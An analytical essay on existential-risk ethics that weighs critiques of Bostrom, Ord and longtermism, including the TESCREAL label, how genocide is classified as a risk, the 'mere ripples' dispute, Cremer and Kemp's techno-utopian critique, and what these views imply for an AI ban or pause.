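James Hughes, a sociologist who once ran the World Transhumanist Association, and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied to Torres and Gebru in 2023, before the *First Monday* paper appeared. They called the TESCREAL label "an excuse for lazy scholarship and bad arguments" and compared the reasoning behind it to a conspiracy theory. They argue that it groups people who disagree about a great deal into one reactionary project. They want a left-wing futurism that corrects the faults of the TESCREAL philosophies and keeps the hope of liberation.

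It is unfair to accuse Gebru and Torres of promoting a conspiracy theory, because they mostly describe public organizations and open friendships. The criticism that their "TESCREAL" label is too loose is harder to answer. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan, a writer familiar with these movements, asks whether the label is informative. Torres says in Truthdig that the TESCREAL bundle of beliefs drives the race to build AGI and also inspires those who want to stop it. A group of beliefs that leads to both conclusions cannot explain why a person holds either one. Torres also describes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as computer scientists from outside these movements who came to share the alarm about AI, so even by Torres's account people can fear extinction from AI without sharing the ideology.

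Torres separates two meanings of existential risk, arguing that readers have no reason to care about the loss of a transhumanist utopia but should care whether everyone dies. Torres doubts only that AI could plausibly kill everyone. The eugenics argument therefore applies to the hoped-for future, while the fear of extinction has to be judged on technical grounds.

Hughes and Sennesh's appeal to the left also shows how selective an account of transhumanism's origins can be. In the 1920s the Marxist scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal wrote hopefully about remaking the human body, and in 1970 the feminist Shulamith Firestone wanted artificial wombs to free women from childbearing. Transhumanists could claim any of them as ancestors. Huxley himself co-wrote *We Europeans* (1935), an attack on Nazi racial science.

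Statistics, like astronomy in Wynter's account, moved beyond the beliefs of its founders. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", developed the idea of correlation to study heredity, and the eugenicists Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher built much of the rest of the field. Researchers in AI ethics now use the same methods to show that an algorithm discriminates. People can still use this history to see where old assumptions may have survived, such as in the idea that a single number measures a person's intelligence.

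Bostrom's paper could drop its entry on "dysgenic" pressures without changing its definition of existential risk or any other risk on its list. But much of its category of crunches depends on the belief that people ought to become greatly enhanced beings. Without that belief, a healthy society that stopped developing would no longer be a disaster. Huxley held the same belief. It is the part of the inheritance that still supports some of the argument, and critics can dispute it without proving anything about eugenics.

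Gebru and Torres's criticism applies even less to the public letters on AI. A person could sign the 2023 statement on extinction while believing that all people matter equally and that nobody should enhance anyone. The criticism is better aimed at OpenAI's stated mission, which is to make sure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". That phrase is a claim about who will gain from the company's product. Evidence about who gains and who is harmed could show whether the claim is true, but Huxley's career cannot.

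## How the definition of existential risk classes past atrocities

Bostrom's descriptions of past atrocities are better evidence of what he means by humanity than the history of the movements he belonged to, because anyone can check what he wrote. Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods examine these descriptions in *Calamity Theory* (2021), mainly in the chapter "Endgame Philosophy." They argue that he sets the threshold for an existential risk too high, that he misses what genocide does to the species, and that "humanity" has become an empty word in his work. His defenders reply that putting the end of the species in a separate category does not trivialize other evils.

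### What Bostrom wrote

Bostrom classes genocide as a "local terminal" risk on his 2002 grid, adding in brackets that this "happened to several Indian nations". He gives permanent enslavement as another example. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) replaces "terminal" with "crushing" but keeps genocide at local scope, which covers harm to one region or to "a distinct group".

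Soon after defining existential risk in 2002, Bostrom says people are badly prepared for such risks because their instincts come from long experience of dangers that societies learned to manage by trial and error. His examples include wild animals, car accidents, earthquakes, the two world wars, smallpox and AIDS. In the sentence that critics quote most often, he writes that these events are tragic for "the people immediately affected", but that from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". His reason is that they "haven't significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness" and have not determined the long-term fate of the species.

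In context, Bostrom is warning against relying on experience, since nobody can learn by trial and error from a disaster that leaves no survivors. His list does not name the Holocaust or the conquest of the Americas, but it includes the Second World War, during which the Holocaust took place, and smallpox, one of the main causes of death among Indigenous Americans during the conquest. Schuster and Woods quote the sentence about ripples but leave out the one that explains it.

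The 2013 paper includes a graph of world population over the previous century. In the caption, Bostrom writes that the Spanish flu, the two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register", though he adds that a close look might reveal a slight slowing of growth. In the main text he calls these events horrible. He also says the graph does not show the worst thing about an existential catastrophe, which is that it would "destroy the future".

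To explain this, he quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because civilization could still have a very long future after the first.

### Is the threshold too high?

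Schuster and Woods say a measure is of little use if it leaves out slavery, the world wars and every genocide in history. They add that nobody could confirm an existential catastrophe, because nobody would be left once it had happened. They find Bostrom's approach callous and think it comes close to excusing the suffering of oppressed peoples on the grounds that something of humanity would survive.

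The point about confirmation is weak. Survivors could observe a permanent dystopia or collapse, and Bostrom counts both as existential risks. Engineers also plan for accidents that have never happened, and a category meant for prevention does not need past examples. The high threshold is also useful because it distinguishes between disasters that people can learn from afterwards and those they have to prevent the first time.

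Avital Balwit makes a more general reply in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, which answers two essays by Torres. She points out that calling one event a genocide and another a murder does not make someone "fine with murders". She was writing about climate change, but the comparison applies equally well to Bostrom's treatment of genocide. Torres objected in *A Harmful Idea* that Balwit worked at the institute Bostrom ran and was therefore defending her boss. Her affiliation is a good reason to check her argument carefully, but it does not make the comparison wrong.

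Schuster and Woods are more convincing when they argue that researchers stop reading some work once they adopt the threshold. In 2013, Bostrom complained that Scopus, a database of academic papers, listed 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. Schuster and Woods repeated the search in March 2020, added other terms, and also searched JSTOR, which mostly holds work in the humanities and social sciences.

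| Search term | Results in Scopus | Results in JSTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Dung beetles | 2,103 | Not reported |
| Existential risk | Just over 100 | Just over 100 |
| Human extinction | 100 | 66,809 |
| Genocide | 7,166 | 43,926 |
| Extinction | 138,280 | 134,089 |

Schuster and Woods conclude that existential-risk researchers ignore a huge body of work on how genocides happen and how to prevent them. The counts show that this work exists, but only the researchers' citations could show whether they ignore it. The JSTOR figure for human extinction is hard to believe, since it would mean that scholars had written more about human extinction than about genocide. The search probably returned any text that contained both "human" and "extinction". Schuster and Woods also warn that psychologists use "extinction" in a different sense. The Scopus figures support Bostrom's complaint, because they show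 about seventy papers on genocide for every one on human extinction.

The charge of neglect is still worth taking seriously. Schuster and Woods report no evidence that Bostrom, or any other scholar in the field, had read Indigenous responses to genocide, such as Whyte's. Historians of genocide know a good deal about how officials turn mass killing into routine work and how neighbours come to accept it. Anyone who worries about what a government might do with a very powerful AI system could use that knowledge.

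### Genocide and the species

Schuster and Woods also argue that genocide meets Bostrom's own definition. They rely on Hannah Arendt, the German-born Jewish political theorist, who wrote that totalitarian ideologies aim at "the transformation of human nature itself" and described the concentration camps as laboratories for testing such changes. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. People who commit genocide try to remove a way of being human from the earth permanently and to replace it with one of their own.
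2. Nothing in human nature prevents people from doing this to any group, so the threat hangs over everyone.
3. A permanent limit on the ways people can be human is a permanent loss of humanity's potential.
4. Genocide is therefore an existential risk in Bostrom's sense.

The first step describes the Nazis well, but it fits less well where settlers killed people mainly to take their land. The third step is open to dispute because Bostrom's definition requires the loss to be drastic as well as permanent. Destroying one people barely reduces humanity's potential if potential means the number of good lives the future could contain, but reduces it much more if potential includes the variety of languages, laws and ways of living that people could develop.

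Schuster and Woods also move too quickly from what killers want to what they achieve. The Nazi state lasted only twelve years, which makes it endurable in Bostrom's terms, but nobody in 1941 knew how long it would last. Bostrom says a risk exists if people have reason at the time to assign it some probability, even if the outcome later turns out to have been impossible. He therefore counts the first atomic test, in 1945, as the first manmade existential risk, because some scientists had feared it would ignite the atmosphere. By the same standard, a permanent Nazi world order was arguably an earlier one. This supports treating genocidal regimes as a possible cause of existential catastrophe, but does not make every genocide an existential risk.

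Bostrom's reasoning also explains why genocide is worse than the same number of unconnected murders. He thinks an existential catastrophe is especially bad because it destroys humanity's future as well as the people then alive. Genocide destroys the future of a single people in the same way. His 2013 grid has no category for that loss, because he reserves its wider scopes for harm to humanity over many generations. The permanent destruction of a people therefore falls in the same row as a recession in one country, though under a higher severity.

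Schuster and Woods claim, more sweepingly, that genocidal thinking originates in attempts to solve existential risks permanently by fixing a definition of the human. Perpetrators of genocide have often said they were saving their own people from destruction, as Nazi propagandists did. This history is a reason to distrust anyone who demands emergency powers in the name of humanity. But most work to reduce AI risk, such as testing a system before its release, doesn't require a definition of the human.

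The chapter *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* objects to the word "existential" itself. Existentialist philosophers such as Simone de Beauvoir and Frantz Fanon wrote about the lived experience of particular people, including how sexism and racism shape it. In their sense, a person whom a state has marked for death faces an existential risk whether or not the species survives. This objection does not refute Bostrom's definition, since he is free to give the word a technical meaning, but it helps explain why people whose communities nearly disappeared may be offended to hear that the danger was not existential.

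### What a population graph leaves out

Schuster and Woods draw on the German philosopher Theodor Adorno to criticize the word "humanity". Adorno attacked the solemn vocabulary of Martin Heidegger and other existentialists as jargon. When "humanity" becomes jargon, he wrote, it is "the most general and empty form of privilege", because it hides differences in power, such as that between people who go hungry and people who have too much. Schuster and Woods think Bostrom's graph hides these differences by showing humanity as a single rising line.

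He uses the graph to correct readers who imagine extinction as a slightly worse version of the Second World War, not, as they claim, to prove that the calamities were not existential. But they are right that a graph of total population leaves out a great deal. In such a graph, a birth in one country offsets a murder in another. In the 1930s the world's population was growing by about 20 million a year, so the six million Jews whom the Nazis and their collaborators murdered amounted to less than four months of growth.

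Past atrocities look different when deaths are measured as a share of the group that suffered them. In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) combined 119 regional estimates of the population of the Americas before Columbus. Their central figure was 60.5 million, and the middle half of their results ran from 44.8 to 78.2 million. They estimate that the population had fallen by about 90% by 1600, to about 6.1 million. The paper's highlights, reproduced in New Savanna's *The origins of the Anthropcene and of the modern world* (2019), give the death toll as 56 million.

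Published accounts differ slightly on what share of the world's population died in the colonization of the Americas. According to YES! Magazine's *How Colonization of the Americas Killed 90 Percent of Their Indigenous People* (2019), Indigenous Americans made up 10% of the world's people before the conquest. If 90% of them died, that was 9% of the world's population. PRI's *European colonization of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population* (2019), an article by the paper's authors, rounds this up to 10% in its headline. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the population estimates.

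| Event | Deaths | Share of the group | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Americas, 1492 to 1600 | About 56 million | About 90% of Indigenous people | 9% to 10% |
| The Holocaust | About 6 million Jews | About two-thirds of Europe's Jews | About 0.3% |

The share of the world's population that died is the better guide to whether the species was in danger, and neither event came close to ending it. It also shows how large the loss in the Americas was, since the same share of today's population would be more than 700 million people. The World's *Chris Brierley*, a page about one of the paper's authors, ranks that loss as the largest human mortality event relative to world population, although the Black Death may have killed a similar share.

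The share of world population killed does not show whom the killers chose. A disease that killed 0.3% of people at random would leave every large community intact. The Nazis, by contrast, killed about 90% of the Jews of Poland and destroyed most of the Yiddish-speaking world.

The share of the group killed reflects this destruction, but not the number of deaths. The murder of an entire people of 500 would count as 100%, higher than the Holocaust. The share also depends on how the group is defined. The Nazis killed about 90% of Polish Jews, two-thirds of European Jews and a little over a third of all Jews.

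"Indigenous people of the Americas" is an even broader category, combining thousands of nations with different histories. Hamilton, Walker and Kesler (2014), in *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*, studied 238 surviving populations in Brazil. All of them had lost many people during and soon after contact with Europeans, but most were growing again within a decade. The study could not include peoples who had died out. LaDuke, quoted by Schuster and Woods, says that more than 2,000 Indigenous nations have gone extinct in the Western Hemisphere. The 90% average combines those nations, for which colonization was terminal in Bostrom's terms, with the ones that recovered, for which it was endurable.

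Neither percentage shows why people died. The Nazis murdered Jews deliberately, but Koch and colleagues attribute most deaths in the Americas to epidemics, made worse by war, slavery and hunger. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* describes a continuing dispute over the causes. The most widely accepted view is that Indigenous people were unusually susceptible to the new diseases, but other researchers give more weight to killing, war, lost infrastructure and falling birth rates. Europeans committed genocides in the Americas, but 56 million is not the number of people killed in them.

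### The dispute over "mere ripples"

Torres used Bostrom's phrase in the title of a short book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?* In 2021 people discussed the book on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Torres had quoted the passage together with Bostrom's explanation and still found the passage callous, so missing context does not explain the whole disagreement.

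The main defence is that Bostrom was describing long-run effects on the species, not how much the victims matter. Balwit supports this by citing another Bostrom paper, "The Future of Humanity", which calls a disaster from which civilization could recover "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres quoted that line but not the next, in which Bostrom says that perhaps people should view both this and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Leaving that out was unfair to Bostrom. Still, the line he wrote plays on Neil Armstrong's words about the Moon to describe a massacre, and he could expect some readers to find that callous.

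Torres has also used the phrase without accusing anyone. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, open their history of the field by saying that present dangers make all the tragedies of human history "mere ripples" by comparison. A writer can evidently use the phrase to compare scale without contempt for the dead.

But the defence depends on Bostrom's factual claims, which are doubtful. Any single disaster will look small beside all the suffering and happiness in human history, so his first claim reflects the size of that total more than the scale of the disaster. His second claim, that none of these disasters determined the long-term fate of the species, is harder to accept. The United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and Bostrom says the bomb introduced the first manmade existential risk, so he cannot easily hold that the war had no effect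 on the species' fate. PRI likewise describes the catastrophe in the Americas as the start of the modern world, because it joined the Americas to the other continents for the first time.

The defence also works better for Bostrom's definition than for his advice about priorities. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that one might argue that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a greater expected value than saving a billion lives. He based this on the assumption that a future life counts as much as a present one, and he called the principle a rule of thumb at best. Someone who followed it would still have a reason to spend money on preventing extinction when the same money could prevent a genocide. Balwit accepts that limited time and money make painful choices of this kind unavoidable. Her disagreement with Torres is therefore partly about whether people who may never exist should count as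 much as people alive today.

In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, Belfield (2021) concedes that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true" but says that newer work, above all Ord's, does not depend on the same assumptions. He does not defend Bostrom's sentence about ripples. His reply may answer the charge that existential-risk writers must be transhumanists, but it does not resolve the problem of genocide, because Ord's definition also leaves out any genocide that does not destroy humanity's longterm potential.

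Nobody in this exchange answers the criticism that Schuster and Woods take from Adorno. Bostrom calls a world war endurable if humanity can recover from it. But the people who recover from a war that kills fifty million are not the people who died in it. Calling both groups "humanity" makes them sound like a single person who was hurt and recovered. This wording lets a writer describe a massacre as something its victims survived, though it does not make the definition of existential risk incoherent.

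The replies do answer the complaint that Bostrom's threshold is too high. A field can study human extinction without belittling smaller disasters, just as a cancer researcher can take heart disease seriously. They leave a narrower complaint unanswered, which is that people in the field could learn from research on genocide and may not have read it.

### How far a few texts represent a field

A close reading of Bostrom's 2002 paper is enough to establish what its definition excludes, which examples he chooses and where a word changes its meaning. But Schuster and Woods also say that the whole field neglects genocide and offers no substantial critique of capitalism. To support that, they would need to show that other researchers share the faults they find in Bostrom.

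Beard and Torres date existential risk as a unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper and call its definition perhaps still the most canonical, so critics have good reason to concentrate on it. His reasons for caring about existential risk are less typical of the field. Beard and Torres describe three overlapping waves of research up to 2020. Bostrom's wave combined transhumanism with utilitarianism, the view that people should create as much well-being as possible. Effective altruists then brought in money and many new researchers, with no prior commitment to transhumanism. A third group came partly from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy.

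Researchers in this third wave also study vulnerability and exposure, meaning how easily a disaster could harm people and whether they are in its path. In 2014 Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh proposed studying the risk that human society would cross a damaging threshold, after which it might have far fewer people, be much less developed, or no longer exist. The collapse of societies in the Americas would be a useful case for this kind of research.

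Schuster and Woods note that most scholars in the field preferred not to insist on total extinction and had moved towards the wider category of "global catastrophic risks", the title of a book that Bostrom co-edited. Schuster is more careful in a later summary, CAPAS's *Anti-Apocalyptic Methods for Apocalypse Studies*, where he agrees with Bostrom that these dangers need urgent study and directs the charge of callousness at methods that Bostrom inspired.

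A co-director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk who replied to Belfield objected strongly to Torres's accusations of white supremacy. He still thought it fair to ask which assumptions the field had inherited from its beginnings in elite British universities and American communities such as the San Francisco Bay Area. He expected people from very different backgrounds to be best at challenging those assumptions.

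The 2002 paper is an even less reliable guide to AI safety. Someone who tests whether a language model deceives its users may never have read Bostrom and has no need to classify genocide. The 2023 statement on extinction does not adopt his threshold either, since it places AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and most pandemics and nuclear wars would leave survivors able to rebuild. To find out whether AI safety researchers neglect past atrocities, a critic would have to examine a broad sample of their work, including papers that do not cite Bostrom.

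## Whose flourishing counts as humanity's potential

Whether every human being has died is a question of fact, but whether the survivors of a disaster have lost their potential also depends on what futures they might otherwise have had and how much those would have been worth. In a 2020 podcast interview, Ord described potential as "the value of the best realistically realizable worlds available to us". In *The precipice*, he writes that losing it means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Applying either description requires a standard for ranking futures, so a definition of existential risk that includes "potential" relies on an idea of the good life.

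Bostrom accepts that any account of risk needs such a standard, and wrote in 2013 that what people should regard as risky depends on an evaluation. His own standard relies heavily on "technological maturity", by which he means a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. In his 2013 paper, he sorts existential risks into four classes and mentions technological maturity in the definition of each.

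| Class | What happens | Does Bostrom think it takes a value judgement to identify? |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | No |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches it | No |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches it in a way that wastes most of the possible value | Yes |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches it with good prospects and later ruins them | Yes |

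### The techno-utopian approach

The most detailed criticism of this standard came from inside the field. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge when Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, gave the field's founding framework the name "techno-utopian approach". Cremer and Kemp (2024) kept the argument when they revised the paper as a book chapter under the same title. They think the approach rests on three ethical assumptions:

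- **Transhumanism.** Posthuman lives could be better than any human life today.
- **Total utilitarianism.** The well-being to maximize is the total across all people and all times, so creating more happy people counts as doing good.
- **Strong longtermism.** In some situations, people ought to choose whatever they expect to have the best effects on the very long-run future.

Together, these three assumptions imply that a fully developed technological future would be enormously valuable, that losing it would be a catastrophe, and that preventing this loss is an overwhelming duty. Cremer and Kemp present the approach as an ideal type, just as we can speak of capitalism even though no two capitalist countries are alike. They do not claim that every author accepts all three.

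Cremer and Kemp compare two futures that both count as existential catastrophes under Bostrom's definition. In one, a nuclear war soon wipes out humanity. In the other, a version of Bostrom's contented world, people live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years but make no major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find this classification hard to accept.

The example reports Bostrom's view fairly, though he does not quite say that the two futures are equally bad. He describes stagnation as of "comparable seriousness" to extinction because both could deprive humanity of nearly all the value of its future. But he also writes that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered, and could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one.

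Cremer and Kemp go further and say that a failure to spread beyond Earth would also count. But Bostrom explains in his notes that a mature civilization only has to be able to develop the relevant technologies easily and quickly, not to use them. People who could settle other planets but preferred to stay on Earth would therefore not be stagnant. They might still fall into his third class, however, which covers a humanity that has mature technology but produces only a small fraction of the value it could have.

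### How common are these values?

Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold the values behind the techno-utopian approach. For transhumanism, they cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom co-founded. Of the 760 members who responded, 90% were men, and the median age was between 30 and 33. Reynolds (2008) reported the same share of men in *Transhumanists as Nihilists* when the association released its third member survey. He was more surprised that almost a third of the respondents expected new technologies to cause an abrupt, cataclysmic change in society by 2040.

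Transhumanists have described themselves in similar terms. Hughes (2001), in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, traced the movement to "white, male, affluent, American Internet culture", though he thought it was becoming more diverse. A decade later IEET, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, summarized another survey in which most respondents were white, male, urban and educated. No political view had a majority, and respondents were widely split over government, with libertarians and anarchists on one side and liberals and socialists among those on the other.

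These surveys are good evidence about who joined transhumanist organizations but much weaker evidence about who shares transhumanist hopes, since people can hold those hopes without joining. Cremer and Kemp concede that nobody knows how many people in the wider population would accept some or all of the movement's premises. The 2007 survey also predates most of today's research on AI safety, so it is not evidence about the people who do that research.

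Their evidence on utilitarianism has a similar limit. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that only consequences make actions right or wrong. Total utilitarians are a subset of that group, so total utilitarianism is a minority view among experts, but the survey doesn't show what the public thinks. The studies they cite on ordinary moral intuitions found support for adding happy people to the world in some contexts but not others, and the answers depended heavily on how the researchers framed the questions.

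Cremer and Kemp also accept that an unpopular view may be true, but they object to relying on it alone. If nobody knows which moral theory is right, a field that recommends policies for everyone takes a risk by basing the definition of its central term on one theory. I think this is their best argument about representativeness, and it would hold even if the transhumanists in the survey had perfectly represented the world's population.

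### The calculation with 10¹⁶ lives

Bostrom's case for putting the future first depends on adding up the value of future lives. To simplify, he assumes that people's lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when the person lives or whether they exist yet. He then supposes that Earth could support a billion people for another billion years.

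1. A billion people (10⁹) for a billion years (10⁹) makes 10¹⁸ years of human life.
2. At roughly 100 years each, that is 10¹⁶ lives.
3. One millionth (10⁻⁶) of one percentage point (10⁻²) is a probability of 10⁻⁸.
4. Cutting the risk of extinction by that much saves, on average, 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

The result is a hundred million lives, or in Bostrom's words at least a hundred times the value of a million. The sum counts people without regard to nationality, language, religion or occupation, so a future herder in Mongolia counts for exactly as much as a future banker in Zurich. That equality is a virtue, but it is a mistake to treat the total as a full account of what humanity could lose. Like Bostrom's population graph, the sum would not show the destruction of a people if an equal number of others replaced them.

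The sum also fits Cremer and Kemp's low-technology world well. It includes only a billion people living sustainably on Earth for a billion years, with no space colonies or digital minds. A society that never advanced beyond today's technology could in principle produce all 10¹⁶ of those lives if it survived that long, and by this measure it would have lost none of its potential.

The low-technology world looks like a loss only beside Bostrom's larger estimates. He estimates that the reachable universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological life, or 10⁵⁴ years of life for minds running on computers. The low-technology world's 10¹⁸ years are one part in ten thousand trillion of the first figure. Calling this world a catastrophe therefore depends on settling space, creating digital people, or future lives being far better than a contented life on Earth.

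The larger numbers also make almost any present good look small. Bostrom gives the estimate for digital minds only a 1% chance of being correct, and still finds that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. His inputs actually imply a figure ten billion times larger. The calculation measures little if an error of this size makes no difference to its conclusion.

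Longtermists have applied such reasoning to donations. Masrani, in *against longtermism*, quotes an example in which a donor called Shivani gives $10,000 to AI safety. If a quadrillion people are still to come, the example equates her gift with saving 100,000 lives, which implies that the gift lowers the risk by one in ten billion, a change too small for anyone to check. The philosopher Alice Crary (2023) objects that longtermists' way of safeguarding humanity's future diverts attention from current misery. Ord, too, says he always found the argument from huge numbers "a bit like a trick", although he could not identify the faulty step.

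### Saving lives in rich and poor countries

Bostrom's sum counts future lives equally, but saving one present life can still be worth more than saving another, because the two may affect the future differently. In his Rutgers philosophy dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) argues that what matters most from a global perspective is how humanity's descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. He uses words such as "important" to refer only to good and bad consequences for the world, not to other moral considerations.

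In the passage that became notorious, he considers the "ripple effects" of saving a life. He argues that saving someone in a rich country may do more for the long-run future, because rich countries produce more innovation and their workers are more productive. He writes that saving lives in rich and poor countries is about equally important by ordinary humanitarian standards. But it now seems more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important", "other things being equal".

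Torres quoted the passage in 2021 and argued that such reasoning reinforces "racial subordination". Some longtermists also disliked it. One admirer of the dissertation thought such a troubling conclusion needed strong historical or economic evidence and a warning against neglecting global poverty. Another critic compared the passage with a 1991 memo from Larry Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, which argued that moving pollution to poor countries was economically efficient.

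Beckstead's defenders stress the words "other things being equal". They argue that other things are far from equal, since saving a life costs orders of magnitude less in a poor country, and the ripple effects would have to outweigh that difference before anyone should redirect a donation. Someone who knew him as a graduate student recalls him giving a tenth of his stipend to global poverty charities. Defenders also point out that the passage is one paragraph in a dissertation of about 200 pages, that he expressly set aside questions of justice, and that they know of no later longtermist work that builds on it.

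This is a good defence of Beckstead's character and of his likely advice to donors, but it does not remove the objection to the principle. Suppose a vaccine is scarce and one dose could save either a person in Malawi or a person in Canada at the same cost. Other things are now equal, and the reasoning favours the Canadian. Most people who believe in equal human worth would test that belief on such a case. Beckstead could reply that justice might override the difference in consequences, but the argument about the future would still favour the Canadian.

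The passage's factual premise is also weaker than it looks. Today's distribution of innovation reflects past investment and exploitation, and it may not last. One defender who disagreed with the passage thought that inequality might make societies unstable and so harm the long-run future. Faster innovation may not help either, because, as Bostrom warns, a civilization could doom itself by acquiring some technologies before it has the insight and coordination to manage them. If he is right, a longtermist cannot assume that saving the most productive workers makes the future better.

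### Leaving the good future open

Ord and Bostrom respond to the charge that they impose one group's idea of flourishing by saying that nobody yet knows what the best future is, and that humanity should survive long enough to find out. In a conversation with the writer Andy Fitch, Ord describes humanity first reaching "existential security", where present risks are low and lasting safeguards are in place. It then begins a "Long Reflection", a public conversation that could last for centuries and that anyone could join.

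Ord wants people to discuss open questions, including whether all humans should keep certain qualities in common, and whether it would be better to unite humanity or to settle many worlds and let each decide for itself. He calls humanity "pluripotent", a biologist's word for a cell that can still develop into many kinds of tissue. Defenders add that supporters of the Long Reflection want to postpone radical enhancement and large-scale space settlement until it is over, which suggests they are not in a hurry to become posthuman.

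Bostrom makes a similar case under the heading "Keeping our options alive". Because people may be confused about what is valuable, he thinks they should preserve and improve their ability to recognize value and act on it. He even suggests that humanity should ideally acquire the means to end its own existence quickly, in the unlikely event that it preferred to do so after long and careful deliberation.

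Ord and Bostrom also deny that concern for the future depends on utilitarianism. Ord appeals to the debt that each generation owes to those before it, and says that the first of ten thousand generations to pass nothing on would be the worst. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw the future of humanity as a network of shared projects, including particular cultural traditions "in all their accidental historic and ethnic diversity". In Adams's view, losing a people's way of life is a loss to the human project, one that Bostrom's sum could not include. Cremer and Kemp reply that such reasons support preventing extinction but not strong longtermism. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) disputes this and outlines an argument that any plausible moral theory leads to a version of the doctrine.

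Ord presents giving future people equal weight as a widening of the moral circle. People who work on global poverty extend their concern across borders, those who work on animal welfare extend it across species, and longtermists extend it across time. If a life mattered 1% less for each year later it began, he argues, an older brother's life would matter more than his younger brother's, which almost nobody believes.

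The argument is persuasive within its limits, and it counts against the view that longtermists care only about people like themselves. But giving each future person equal weight does not settle what would be good for them. Las Casas, for example, counted Indigenous people as members of the human family and was still sure that they needed to become Christian.

### Does calling stagnation a catastrophe settle the answer?

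Bostrom says "purely descriptive criteria" are enough to identify permanent stagnation. He is right in the sense that whether a society can build a particular machine is a matter of fact, but the decision to list stagnation among the catastrophes is a value judgement. Similarly, if a government defined poverty as not owning a car, officials could count the poor without making any value judgements, because whoever wrote the definition had already made one. Bostrom acknowledges in the same passage that existential risk is partly an evaluative concept.

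His best defence of that decision is that capability adds options. People with mature technology can still choose to live simply, while people who can never develop it have no choice. Even someone who is not a transhumanist can prefer to have that choice. A low-technology society also could not stop some asteroids or survive the brightening of the Sun.

However, new capabilities close options as well as open them. Nobody today can choose to live in a world without nuclear weapons, as everyone did in 1900. Bostrom himself thinks some technologies might be so destructive that humanity could survive them only under mass surveillance, and he notes that such surveillance could entrench a repressive regime. A people who valued privacy, or independence from any world authority, might have more of what they wanted if certain technologies were never developed.

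Ord's treatment of collapse raises the same difficulty. He told Fitch that a catastrophe that permanently reduced humanity to foraging would leave it with "very meager options". In his example the disaster has also ruined the environment, so almost anyone would call it terrible. But Cremer and Kemp point out that he does not explain why farming, cities, writing or states should bring humanity closer to its potential. Someone who most values freedom or equality might not find a long future without industry abhorrent. They also note that the last chapter of *The precipice* dwells admiringly on expansion into space. The review in The New York Review of Books also mentions Ord's hope that our descendants may colonize entire galaxies.

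Ord's account also has a problem of timing. He wants humanity to achieve security first and reflect on its potential afterwards, yet people have to know what their potential is before they can tell what threatens it. Cremer and Kemp offer a partial answer: people can agree to prevent some disasters without agreeing on an ideal, since almost nobody would want to live through a nuclear winter. That answer works for extinction and the worst dystopias, but not for stagnation, because reasonable people disagree about it.

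Later reflection may also lack the authority that critics want it to have. Bostrom imagines a reliable genie who offers humanity any future it likes. Even if everyone agreed on a choice, he says, they could unknowingly choose a dismally flawed future. He leaves the content of the good future open in the sense that people have yet to discover it. Cremer and Kemp want people to decide together which risks are worth taking, whether or not a correct answer exists. A society that deliberated for centuries and then gave up advanced technology forever would meet their standard for a legitimate choice, even though the choice might be catastrophic by Bostrom's standard.

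Cremer and Kemp propose that scientists study the probability of global catastrophes and of human extinction, while moral philosophers separately ask how bad extinction would be and what forms of society are worth having. This division would prevent a common confusion. Journalists have often reported Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century as the chance of extinction. But the division would also leave permanent tyranny to the philosophers, even though preventing it requires as much evidence about causes as preventing a pandemic does. Cremer and Kemp suggest that the philosophers start with dystopias that most moral theories reject, which seems more promising than trying to agree on humanity's full potential.

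### What the choice of ideal changes for AI

How someone defines humanity's potential can affect their view of a ban on AI. Bostrom expects a technologically mature civilization to be able to create superintelligent minds. A ban on superintelligence that could never be lifted would keep humanity below technological maturity, so he would have to count it as a cause of permanent stagnation. Someone who cares only about preventing extinction would not object to the ban on those grounds.

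A pause is different because Bostrom calls even a delay of several million years "brief" compared with the future he has in mind, and a law that later generations could repeal would leave their options open. His view of potential therefore gives AI companies no reason to hurry. Cremer and Kemp criticize Ord for ranking AI as the greatest existential risk while recommending research on safe AI rather than delay or democratic control. They attribute this to technological determinism or a techno-utopian preference. In his 2020 interview, Ord gave the practical reason that if one country held back, others could run ahead. That reason is closer to determinism than to a love of technology, and it is a political judgement that new agreements could overturn.

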